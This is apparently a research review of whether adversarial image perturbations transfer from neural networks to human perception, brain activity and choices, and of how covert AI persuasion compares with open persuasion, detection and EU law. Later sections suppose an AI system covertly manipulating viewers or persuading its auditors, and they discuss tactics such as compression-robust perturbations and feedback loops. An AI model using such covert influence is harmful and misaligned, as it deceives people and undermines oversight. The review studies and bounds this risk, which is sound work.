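The clearest reason for caution about the effect of adversarial images on people is that few independent laboratories have studied it. In social priming, the original authors often replicated results that outsiders never did, so another success at Google would be less informative than one elsewhere. Related experiments are not a substitute for direct replication. For example, *Subliminal Priming*, a review article, says that Karremans and colleagues verified Vicary's claim, although they tested iced tea in a laboratory and called Vicary's study a hoax.

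Small flaws in an experiment can also produce small effects. Veerabadran and colleagues asked participants to use their own judgement but told them that their answers would be compared with a machine's on the same task. Some participants may have tried to guess what a machine would choose. If one in ten did so and was right 70% of the time, while everyone else guessed at random, the overall rate would be 52%. There is no evidence that this happened, but a replication could easily leave out the remark about the machine.

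Exaggeration from very small samples is much less of a concern here. With about 9,300 trials, a shift of roughly 1.2 points would be statistically significant, so journals' preference for significant results could not by itself make a published figure of 2 points many times too large.

The bias also grew with ε, which is even harder to attribute to chance or selective analysis. This growth appeared in all three paired-picture experiments, although it was steeper for some classes than others. Social priming studies usually compared a prime with no prime, so they had no such gradient to test. In masked priming, Vorberg's arrows had a stronger effect as the gap before the target grew. A gradient does not rule out every flaw, because people trying to think like a machine would also find stronger perturbations easier to read.

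A direct replication would be feasible. If an outside team showed each person 96 of the 384 pairs at ε = 2, and both correlations were 0.01, it would need about 115 people for 80% power to detect a true rate of 52%, and about 800 to detect a rate of 51%.

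## Can optimisation do what hand-picked primes could not?

Optimisation has produced image changes that alter people's answers far more often than hidden words do, but the strongest of these changes are large enough to see. Fainter changes have sharply shifted the activity of neurons in monkeys, though nobody tested whether the monkeys saw anything different. Almost all tests of small perturbations in people have concerned which object or animal a picture resembles, so the effect on trust, mood or preference is unknown.

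### The search argument

Psychologists chose masked primes by hand, and an experiment could use only one or two words, such as "thirst" and "dry" or the name of an iced tea. Weak results from so few stimuli do not show how strong the best possible stimulus would be. A computer can search a far larger set and repeat the search for each picture and purpose. If a rare pattern has a large effect, optimisation might find it when a psychologist working from a list of words would not.

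With ε = 2, each of the 196,608 values in a small photograph can take five levels, so the number of possible versions has about 137,000 digits. Most of them look like faint noise and probably have no effect.

A toy model shows why the search method matters more than the size of the set. Suppose changing any one colour value by a small fixed amount raises or lowers a viewer's leaning towards "dog" by c, depending on the direction of the change. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has n = 150,528 values. If a program picks every direction at random, most of the effects cancel and the total is typically about √n × c, or 388c. If it picks every direction correctly, the total is n × c, which is 388 times as much. Trial and error cannot close that gap, because even the best of a million random patterns would be only about five times as strong as a typical one.

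Nobody can measure the right directions in a person, so the program takes them from a network. If the network is right about a share q of the values, the total is:

(2q − 1) × n × c

At q = 0.50 the network does not help at all, but at q = 0.51 the pattern is already nearly eight times as strong as a typical random one. Real vision does not add up thousands of tiny pushes this neatly, but the calculation shows that the search argument depends on how well the network's slopes match the viewer's.

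The argument is weaker against masked words than it first appears. Experimenters chose "thirst" because everyone knows what it means, and there may be no string of letters that makes people think of drinking more effectively. In the one thirst experiment that compared hidden and readable words, the readable ones were no more persuasive, which suggests a better hidden word would not have achieved much. Masked words also lose most of their effect within about a tenth of a second, and no choice of word is likely to prevent that. An optimised perturbation avoids this problem because it stays on the screen with the photograph, but its effect then has to compete with the photograph's.

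### Networks that resist attacks are better guides

The 2023 experiment by Gaziv and colleagues is the best test of the argument because it compared perturbations of equal size from different sources. Participants saw each picture for 200 ms without a mask, then chose among nine buttons, one for each kind of animal. The buttons changed places on every trial, so nobody could learn to press a particular one in response to a few cat-like edges. Participants had no time limit for answering, and the program corrected their mistakes only on unaltered pictures.

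Attacks that only pushed the network away from the correct animal made about 90% of people's answers wrong. Attacks that pushed it towards a chosen animal led people to pick that animal about 60% of the time. Random guessing would pick it 11% of the time, but people rarely guess when they see an ordinary photograph of a dog, and they almost never call it a crab.

Both rates include a correction for inattention. Some trials showed only a blue circle or triangle, and the researchers used mistakes on these to estimate how often each person answered regardless of the picture. The 90% and 60% are therefore estimates for attentive viewers, and the raw rates would be somewhat lower.

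These results came from robust networks. A standard network that differed only in its training had no targeted effect. A standard network learns from ordinary photographs. When a robust network is trained, a program alters each photograph, within a fixed limit, to mislead the network, which must learn to label the altered version correctly. The network therefore can't rely on faint patterns that a small change would reverse, and has to use features that survive, such as the outline of a body. People use those features too. In the toy model, robust training raises q.

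Gaziv and colleagues trained networks to three levels of robustness, and the middle level gave the most efficient attacks. Even that network was an imperfect stand-in for a person, because people needed a perturbation about twice as strong as a similar robust network did before their answers changed equally often.

The researchers also tested something close to a hand-picked stimulus. They blended in as much of a real photograph of the target animal as the size limit allowed, roughly a quarter of the way from one typical photograph to another. A faint photograph of a frog had no measurable effect, and people still named the original animal, whereas an optimised pattern of the same size made most viewers answer "frog". This comparison supports the search argument more directly than anything in the priming literature, because both stimuli had the same purpose and the same limit.

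When the starting picture was pure random noise, people chose the target 70% of the time, although the result did not look convincing for some animals. The method could also target two animals at once, and the optimiser often combined their features in one body instead of placing them side by side. With three animals, success depended much more on the starting picture.

The search also takes little computing power. After about eight days of training the network on four processors, one graphics processor could produce 100 pictures in under five minutes, or roughly 29,000 a day.

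### How large were the changes?

Gaziv and colleagues limited each perturbation by its ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values. Their limit was 30. They scaled the values from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 255, so the typical change per value is:

255 × 30 / √150,528 ≈ 20

That is a root-mean-square average, and the ℓ2 norm does not limit each value separately. So an optimiser could use the entire allowed distance to turn 300 of the picture's 50,176 pixels from black to white. The table converts some other distances for pictures of the same size.

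| Difference between two pictures | ℓ2 norm | Typical change per value, out of 255 |
|---|---|---|
| Every value changed by 2, the smallest limit in the Google experiments | 3 | 2 |
| Best robust network moves 10% of answers to the target | 9 | 6 |
| Every value changed by 16, the largest limit in the Google experiments with pairs of pictures | 24 | 16 |
| Robust network moves about 60% of answers to the target | 30 | 20 |
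| A blended-in photograph moves 10% of answers to the target | 47 | 31 |
| Two typical photographs | 130 | 85 |
| All black and all white | 388 | 255 |

Gaziv and colleagues call 30 a low budget because random changes of that size do not stop people recognising objects. But an attentive viewer could probably see an average change of 20, which is well above the levels at which people spotted most of the altered bird photographs. Seen for a fifth of a second, the change might look like part of the animal.

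The second row is more relevant to hidden influence. With changes of about 6 levels per value, the best robust network could already lead people to name a particular wrong animal in one answer out of ten. The Google researchers made perturbations of similar size with standard networks in 2023, and people made few errors when naming those pictures. An attacker limited to faint changes would therefore gain more from a better network than from a slightly larger ε. But a change of 6 levels may still be visible, and the experiment did not measure whether people noticed it.

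### Steering neurons in a monkey's brain

If the network is the limiting factor, a researcher could try fitting it to the brain being studied. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) did this with three macaques in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*. The researchers recorded from the inferior temporal cortex, the late visual area that Guo and colleagues had also studied.

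The procedure took two days. On the first day, the monkey saw more than 10,000 photographs while electrodes recorded the responses of about ten sites in its brain. Overnight, the researchers fitted a robust network to those responses and used it to alter a new set of photographs. A typical goal was to raise the activity of one site while leaving the others unchanged. On the second day, they showed the same monkey the original and altered photographs and recorded from the same sites.

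They measured the shifts in units of σ, the standard deviation of a site's responses to about 50 ordinary photographs. About 95% of normal responses fall within a range 4σ wide. The typical shift in the intended direction was 2.7σ, about two and a half times the unwanted shift in other directions. In one of the clearest cases, a site fired at between 54 and 294 spikes per second for ordinary photographs and averaged 514 for the altered ones. The researchers also made the activity of six sites spell out a recognisable "MIT" across a series of recordings, using crops of smartphone photographs that changed about as often as a person's gaze moves.

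Gaziv and colleagues describe the altered photographs as nearly imperceptible, but they judged this by eye and ran no detection test. They also did not measure the monkeys' behaviour, so both versions may have looked the same to the animals. They suggest that many patterns of activity in this area may correspond to the same perception. If so, an optimiser could change the neurons' activity a great deal without changing what the animal sees. They speculate that such changes might still affect connected areas, such as the amygdala, which is involved in emotion, but nobody has tested this.

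The method also required electrodes in the brain the researchers wanted to influence. It required a new perturbation for every photograph, because their network predicted that a single fixed pattern, added to any picture, would on average have no effect. An attacker therefore could not put the same pattern on every advertisement. Finally, controlling ten sites does not establish control over the rest of an area with about ten million neurons.

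The network also tended to overestimate the real shifts, typically predicting between 2.5σ and 8σ for individual photographs. An optimiser picks the patterns with the highest predicted effects, and some of those predictions are high only because the network is wrong. This is regression to the mean, as with the participants whose awareness scores were low partly by bad luck.

Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, confirmed in two other monkeys that robust networks are better guides. They fitted a robust and a standard network to the same sites, and the two predicted responses to ordinary photographs about equally well. They then used each network to make series of pictures meant to raise or lower a site's activity in even steps. The correlation between the planned steps and the actual activity was 0.855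 for the robust network and 0.470 for the standard one in the first monkey, and 0.711 and 0.308 in the second.

A network can therefore predict a brain well on ordinary pictures and still steer it badly. *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* notes that networks that fail at steering tend to produce very fine patterns, which neurons respond to weakly. Some of these networks can nevertheless predict which pictures made with other networks will work, so an attacker might use one network to create perturbations and another to choose among them.

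### What about human brains?

In their 2025 study, McNeal and Ratan Murty used existing brain scans of four people looking at 1,000 photographs, and measured no new responses. They fitted networks to the scans, attacked the networks, and recorded how much the predicted responses changed. They say their predictions "must be validated in new neuroscience experiments".

Their results give some reason to doubt that the faintest perturbations would work. Attacks on one standard network barely affected the others, even though all of them predicted the scans about equally well. If a change affects only the network it was designed for, there is little reason to expect it to affect a person. Attacks on robust networks transferred better, which makes them more likely to affect real brains, but they needed larger changes that were easier to see. When the researchers aimed these attacks at a region that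 responds to faces, the pictures visibly became more or less face-like.

Researchers have since measured human responses to optimised pictures, though not to subtle changes. In a talk listed in Vision Sciences Society's *Functional Organization of Visual Pathways 2* (2026), Margaret Henderson and colleagues described using an image generator to create pictures that should strongly activate chosen brain regions. They scanned 12 new people, and the regions responded as predicted, more selectively than they did to natural photographs. The pictures could also activate one of two neighbouring face regions more than the other. Unlike the monkey experiments, this method did not require a recording from each viewer, because the network had learned from other people's scans. But the researchers made entire pictures, and anyone could see what was in them.

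### An optimiser also finds the network's mistakes

A network may guide the search well near ordinary photographs but badly elsewhere. Reznik and colleagues looked for such failures using pictures that one robust network confidently labelled as, say, a lion and another as a race car. When people chose between the two labels, each network predicted their choices no better than chance, with accuracy from 48.6% to 51.3%.

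The average agreement across the four networks had to be 50%, because whenever two networks disagree and a person must choose between their labels, the person agrees with exactly one of them. The important finding is that none of the four stood out. In the researchers' simulations, a network that categorised pictures as people do would have matched about 86% of the answers. Confusing pictures don't explain the failure, because even when all ten viewers of a picture gave the same answer, the networks agreed with them only about half the time.

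An attacker would not choose pictures on which networks disagree. But an optimiser that follows one network cannot distinguish a feature that people share from a quirk of that network, and Reznik and colleagues showed that robust networks still have many quirks. Each of their four networks matched between 64.6% and 72.0% of people's answers on pictures designed to make the other three disagree. Checking a perturbation against networks that were not used to make it should therefore remove some of the failures, but not all of them. Dujmović and colleagues found that people often rejected labels on which nine or ten standard networks agreed.

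This result is consistent with the 60% success rate from 2023. Reznik and colleagues set no limit on how far their pictures could differ from real photographs, and robust training governs a network's behaviour only near real photographs. The 2023 perturbations stayed much closer, although they were about ten times as large as the changes the best network had learned to resist. Together, the two studies suggest that, past some point, a longer search mostly finds errors in the network that only new data from people can correct.

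Wei and colleagues tried collecting such data from the people they wanted to influence. They had 18 people each name about 500 ambiguous handwritten digits, and fitted a separate network to each person's answers. For pairs of these people, they then generated digits meant to look like, for example, a 3 to one person and a 7 to the other. The pairs split between the two intended answers, in either direction, only about 3 percentage points more often than they had on the first set of digits. When they did split, the share of cases in which each person gave the answer meant for them rose by about 12 points.

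These gains are modest and come from an easy kind of picture, but 500 quick answers were enough to target an individual slightly better. The experiment needed no electrodes, and a website that records its visitors' clicks could collect similar answers.

### Which judgements has anyone managed to change?

Both Google papers raise the possibility of altering how trustworthy someone looks. Elsayed and colleagues imagined someone trying to affect an election with a photograph of a politician that viewers find unusually trustworthy or untrustworthy. Five years later, Veerabadran and colleagues left the question open. No published study seems to have tested whether a small perturbation can change perceived trustworthiness, the viewer's mood, a preference between products, or memory for a picture, though a small study could easily have gone unnoticed.

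The closest work on trustworthiness used larger edits. *Subjective Face Transform using Human First Impressions* (2023) describes a program that alters faces to look more or less trustworthy, dominant or attractive. Its developers had 54 people compare pairs of faces to check whether the edits matched human impressions. The program could change facial features, which is closer to retouching a portrait than to adding faint noise. The study shows that a program can use trustworthiness as a target, which an attacker would need before trying subtler edits.

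For emotion, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability*, generated faces that a network could not clearly classify as one of two expressions, such as anger or fear. They showed 1,678 faces for 200 ms each and asked people to choose among six emotions. The results came from 66 attentive participants, with about 13 answers per face. For nearly 80% of the faces, more than 60% of the answers were one of the two intended emotions. If people had answered at random, only about 3% of the faces would have exceeded that 60% threshold. But participants judged what each face expressed, which is different from feeling the emotion themselves, and the researchers did not ask how anyone felt. They also created each face from scratch, so the study did not test faint changes to a real photograph.

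An effect lasted beyond the altered picture only when the target was learning. *L-WISE* (2024) taught people to sort unfamiliar images into categories. It used a robust network to choose easier examples first and to strengthen the features of the correct category, then gradually reduced the strengthening during training. This combination shortened training and made people more accurate on later, unaltered images. The learners wanted to know the categories, and the alterations pointed to the right answers, so the result does not show whether similar alterations could teach people something false or something they were not trying to learn.

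A direct test of trustworthiness would be straightforward to run. Researchers could train a robust network on people's ratings of faces, then use it to perturb photographs within a small ε. They would show people two versions of the same face, one perturbed towards "trustworthy" and the other towards an unrelated trait, such as "older", and ask in turn which looked more trustworthy and which looked older, as the Google researchers did with cats and trucks. This would be a better control than mirroring the perturbation, as in one of the Google experiments, because a face is nearly symmetrical and much of the mirrored pattern would land on matching features.

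Such an experiment might find a larger effect than the ones on objects. A perturbation has to overcome everything else in a photograph before someone calls a dog a frog, but it might nudge a rating of trustworthiness from 5 to 5.1 without contradicting anything the viewer can see. But people may disagree more about which faces look trustworthy than about which animals are frogs, which would leave less of a shared standard for a network to match. The optimiser might also raise ratings by slightly lifting the corners of the mouth, which researchers could detect by asking other viewers whether the face was smiling.

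A clear shift in ratings would show only that the alteration changed people's impression of a picture. To test whether it also affects decisions, the researchers could give participants a few dollars and let them entrust some of the money to the person in the photograph. Repeating the choice a day later with the unaltered photograph would test whether the effect lasts, as it would have to in the election example.

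## Could a capable AI system influence people this way?

An AI system that controlled the images people see might be able to shift a small share of their choices with changes too faint to notice. Researchers have tested this mainly by asking people what a picture resembles. The same system could probably influence more people by openly editing pictures or by talking to them. Faint changes would therefore appeal mainly to an attacker who needed to stay hidden.

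### How researchers describe the risk

In a short talk, *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who worked on both Google papers, called the targeted manipulation of people one of his largest medium-term fears about AI. He said he sometimes scrolled through Twitter for two hours and then wondered what he had been doing, even though its algorithm only rearranged existing posts. He thought he "wouldn't stand a chance" against a system that could use his online history to generate video, audio and text aimed at his "particular brain".

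He offered adversarial images as a sign that such control may be possible. An attacker can make a network assign almost any label to a picture, and the experiments show that a little of this control carries over to people. He concluded that we should worry more about "manipulative superstimuli", content engineered to affect people more strongly than ordinary content.

During the talk, he showed the audience two pictures altered with ε = 2 and asked which looked more like a cat. By his estimate, about 50% more hands went up for the picture perturbed towards "cat", a 60 to 40 split. In the published experiment, people chose the predicted picture on only 52% of trials at that limit. Audience members could see each other's hands, and he may have picked an unusually effective pair, so the vote is poor evidence of the typical effect size.

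The talk also combines the risk of addictive videos, whose content is fully visible, with the risk of faint perturbations that change a viewer's judgement without their knowledge. These risks need different evidence. The Google experiments tested perturbations, so they support the fear of addictive videos only by analogy.

Veerabadran and colleagues write that someone might use perturbations to bias perception or choices in daily life, and that a weak effect on each person could still be reliable across a population. Because a program generates the perturbations, an attacker could use them on a very large scale. They add that the degree of concern should depend on which impressions a perturbation can change. In their account for general readers, Elsayed and Mozer stress that people still see the original object clearly.

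The press was less careful in 2018. MIT Technology Review illustrated its article *Human brains and AIs can be hacked with these weird tweaked photos* with the picture of a cat that looks like a dog. "Hacked" suggests that somebody took control of a brain, but the experiment had only made people somewhat less accurate at naming pictures they glimpsed. The article itself was milder, and discussed how the research could improve AI systems and whether self-driving cars would recognise every stop sign.

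### What would an attack need?

An attacker would need to control the images people see, predict how viewers respond to them, and target a judgement that matters. The attacker would also need feedback on whether the attack was working, and a perturbation that survives compression and resizing.

Social networks, advertisers and image generators already control images on a large scale, and how many people see an image may matter more than how strongly it affects each of them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, point out that exposure to digital content varies far more than its persuasiveness per viewing. But unlike participants in the paired-picture experiments, people looking at a news feed would see one version of a photograph for a moment, and nobody would ask them about it.

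The closest everyday equivalent may be the work of people who compare two similar outputs from an image generator and pick the better one. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the related danger that a misaligned AI system might persuade its auditors.

An attacker needs a good model of viewers to predict their responses. Dujmović and colleagues found, using fooling images, that standard networks are poor models. Robust networks are better, but their largest effects came from changes that people could probably see. The most precise control so far was over neurons in monkeys, and it required electrodes in the brain.

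Tailoring content to one person may also add less than Sohl-Dickstein feared. Argyle (2025) tested four kinds of persuasive AI and found no evidence that messages customised to the individual worked much better than a generic one. That result concerns political text, and pictures may differ. In the experiment with ambiguous handwritten digits, networks fitted to individual people's answers gave a modest gain.

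The largest gap in the evidence concerns what the perturbations target. Making an image look slightly more like a cat has no persuasive value, and no published study seems to have shown that a faint perturbation can make a face look more trustworthy or a product more desirable.

An attacker could use feedback such as clicks and purchases to discard perturbations that fail and improve the rest, and a capable AI system could run the tests without help. But detecting small effects requires large samples. If each person makes one choice, telling 52% from 50% takes nearly 10,000 people per version, which a large website could easily find but a local campaign could not.

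There is indirect evidence that a perturbation can survive resizing, because the online Google experiments worked on participants' own screens.

JPEG compression is a harder test. It divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of 64 patterns from smooth to fine, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step. Suppose a perturbation changes every brightness value in a block by 2. Its total strength is:

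√(64 × 2²) = 16

If the change looks like random noise, it spreads across all 64 patterns and shifts each by about 2. A typical medium-quality setting uses steps of 10 or more, so a shift of 2 in a pattern that was almost absent rounds back to zero. Most of the 16 may fall on one pattern if the change is smooth, and it can then survive the rounding. So an attacker would do better with broad, soft shapes than with fine grain, and could include compression in the optimisation. This calculation covers only the picture, and the effect on people could shrink by more or less than the change in the picture does.

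### A million viewers

Suppose a million people see a photograph before choosing between two options, and 5% of them are undecided. Without a perturbation, these 50,000 people would split evenly. If the perturbation makes 52% of them choose as the attacker intends, the number of choices it changes is:

1,000,000 × 0.05 × (0.52 − 0.50) = 1,000

If 1,000 of 50,000 undecided viewers switch from one option to the other, the gap between the options changes by 2,000, because each switch takes one from one side and adds one to the other. That could decide a very close election. Chance alone would typically move either option's total by about √(50,000 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 112, so a shift of 1,000 is reliable for the group, even though 49 out of 50 undecided viewers would choose as they would have anyway.

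The 52% figure is the weakest part of the example. It comes from the question about omelettes, where people had little besides the perturbations to guide them. An undecided voter can also consider parties, policies and the opinions of friends. If these reduced the effect to a tenth of its size, the rate would be 50.2% and only 100 choices would change, which is less than the usual variation due to chance. The example also assumes that the effect lasts until people choose, and that the other side doesn't use the same method.

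The attacker might not be able to tell whether the full effect had occurred. Unless he knew who was undecided, he would be looking for 1,000 extra choices in a million, a difference of 0.1 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, he would need to show each version of the picture to about 3.9 million people.

### Edits that anyone can see

An attacker who doesn't mind visible changes can have much larger effects. *Visual Persuasion* (Cherep et al., 2026) used AI to improve photographs of hotels, houses, products and job candidates. An image generator edited each photograph according to a written instruction, and the program revised the instruction using an AI model's feedback, for up to 30 rounds. The edits added plants and warm lighting to hotels, showed houses at twilight without their power lines, and dressed job candidates in suits.

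The researchers then asked 64 people to make 30 choices each between two pictures. Each photograph had three versions: the original, a one-shot edit that the image generator made from a basic instruction, and the optimised version. The researchers compared three ways of optimising the instruction.

| How the program revised the instruction | Original chosen | One-shot edit chosen | Optimised version chosen |
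|---|---|---|---|
| It kept a new edit only if an AI judge preferred it | 29.9% | 55.6% | 68.4% |
| It ran a contest between two edits and revised the loser | 28.9% | 58.8% | 66.3% |
| It followed an AI critic's written comments | 30.1% | 62.2% | 61.5% |

The rows add up to about 150% because each figure is the share of a version's own pairings that it won. Three versions make three pairings, each with one winner, but each version appears in only two of them, so the shares add up to 3/2. The 68.4% for the optimised version therefore includes pairings with the one-shot edit as well as with the original. In direct pairings with the original, people chose the optimised picture about 74% of the time, averaged over the four kinds of photograph, based on the coefficients in a further analysis.

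As with adversarial images, the researchers optimised against an AI model, without human feedback during the process, and the effect transferred to humans. But most of the effect came from the one-shot edit. Optimising for longer against the AI judge made people only slightly more likely to choose the picture, and only the method in the top row improved on the one-shot edit by a statistically significant margin.

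These choices are closer to real decisions than the question about omelettes, because people were picking a hotel to book or a candidate to hire. However, they don't clearly show manipulation, because some edits added a pool or a patio to a house. Preferring a house with a pool is sensible, even if the pool exists only in the edited image.

### Open and covert conversations

Hackenburg and colleagues had AI systems and people compete to change strangers' opinions by text. Across four experiments, they recorded 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the experiments on opinions, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it, and rated it again. The AI systems were more persuasive than every group of human persuaders. They moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours preparing.

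The advantage seems to come from how much the AI systems wrote. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI system to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the debaters. The total number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims.

In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, an AI system raised the average donation by 21 pence, while professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

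Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that the conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, which is a long time for someone who isn't being paid to take part.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in more ordinary use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups that each used a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them had a single openly persuasive conversation afterwards.

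Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), while the open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive three-question scale, the covert effect was statistically significant but about a tenth as large as the open one.

One reason is that the subject often didn't come up. Even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy, 40% of the users in the covert group never encountered basic income. When the chatbot did raise basic income, it typically spent 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

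The comparison is somewhat unfair to covert persuasion, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately. But more exposure did not seem to make covert persuasion more effective. Users whose habits gave the chatbot the most opportunities to persuade them had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those whose habits gave it the fewest, and their views did not change more.

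Users could read the covert arguments but did not know the chatbot's purpose, so this is closer to unattributed influence than to subliminal influence. The result is also a reason not to assume that a weak influence grows with repetition. Seeing a thousand perturbed photographs may not affect someone a thousand times as much as seeing one, although images and arguments could differ in this.

An attacker using open conversation would also need to reach far fewer people than in the million-viewer example. At 21 points per person, changing 1,000 choices would take about 4,800 conversations. If the effect faded as much as in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, it would take roughly 32,000 conversations for 1,000 choices to still be changed months later. However, it is much easier to show someone a photograph than to hold their attention for a quarter of an hour.

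Even strong effects in experiments have not yet led to obvious influence elsewhere. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that there is no real-world evidence of such influence, although every political campaign and intelligence agency can use the technology.

### Is hidden influence harder to stop?

Someone worried about adversarial images could object to comparing them by strength. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A faint perturbation gives people no reasons to inspect, and if nobody notices it, an attacker could keep using it for years without complaint.

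This is a good argument for taking weak effects seriously. People who used Velez and colleagues' covert chatbot rated it slightly more biased than the unmodified one and were less willing to recommend it, so a company that deployed such a chatbot could lose customers. The company would run less risk by changing images by two levels per colour value. Warnings reduced the effect of flashed brand names in one experiment, but a person warned about image perturbations would not know which way to correct their judgement.

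Software can detect changes that people miss. Anyone who has the original photograph can subtract it from the altered copy to find every changed value. If a website shows different perturbations to different users, investigators can download the same picture from several accounts and compare the copies. Velez and colleagues suggest similar audits for chatbots, in which outsiders check whether answers to the same questions have changed.

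Detection is harder if a campaign publishes only the altered photograph. An investigator could run it through ordinary networks and look for strange answers, such as an omelette labelled "cat". That would not work for a perturbation towards "trustworthy", because there is no correct answer to compare with the network's. Small differences in pixel values are not suspicious in themselves, since cameras and compression also produce them.

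Websites could weaken perturbations without detecting them by slightly blurring, resizing or recompressing every picture. An attacker could prepare for these changes, but each one would leave fewer usable patterns. Cherep and colleagues tested a related defence against visible edits, in which an AI model evened out irrelevant differences between two pictures before people chose. After three rounds, people chose the optimised picture about 55% of the time instead of 74%. None of these defences would work if the attacker owned the website, so that case would need outside audits.

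The need for secrecy also limits what an attacker can achieve. People who had been told what to look for spotted most of the altered bird photographs at ε = 4, so an attacker who raises ε to get a stronger effect gives up much of the method's secrecy.

### Would EU law forbid it?

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans some uses of subliminal techniques. The EU amended the Act in 2026 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026; EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), postponing some obligations and banning AI tools that create fake nude images of people or child sexual abuse material. The Parliament describes the Act's main provisions as unchanged, and neither its summary nor ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* (November 2026) lists a change to the ban on subliminal techniques.

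The ban applies only if every element in the table is present.

| Element of Article 5(1)(a) | A photograph perturbed at ε = 2 |
|---|---|
| Someone markets, puts into service or uses an AI system | Probably met if a company uses AI to alter and deliver the pictures; less clear if a person posts a finished picture by hand |
| The system deploys subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones | Probably met, because people can barely detect the change and typically feel that their choices are arbitrary |
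| The objective or effect is to distort behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision | Doubtful as an effect, since about one undecided choice in 50 would change; an attacker's objective might be enough |
| People take a decision they would not otherwise have taken | Met for 1,000 people in the example above, but nobody could identify them |
| This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | Unlikely for a choice of soft drink; possible for a fraudulent investment or a dangerous product |

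In 2025 the European Commission published non-binding guidelines on interpreting the ban, which define subliminal techniques broadly. According to the law firm Freshfields, the definition covers techniques that can influence people who are unaware of the influence, how it works or its effects. One example is an image hidden inside other visual content. A perturbation could therefore count as subliminal even if viewers saw it, provided they did not realize it had influenced them. A court would still have to decide what counts as proof that someone was unaware, which psychologists have not settled.

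Significant harm is the hardest requirement to meet. According to another law firm, DLA Piper (2025), the guidelines exclude manipulation from the ban if it is not likely to cause such harm. A prosecutor who showed that a perturbation had shifted 1,000 votes might still have to argue that this counted as harm under the Act. American broadcasting regulators avoided this problem in 1974 by objecting to the intention to deceive.

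An older European rule could be easier to apply to advertising because it does not require proof of significant harm. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* notes that Article 9 of the Audiovisual Media Services Directive prohibits subliminal techniques in commercial communications. A perturbed television advertisement might therefore break the rule even if it promoted an ordinary product such as iced tea.
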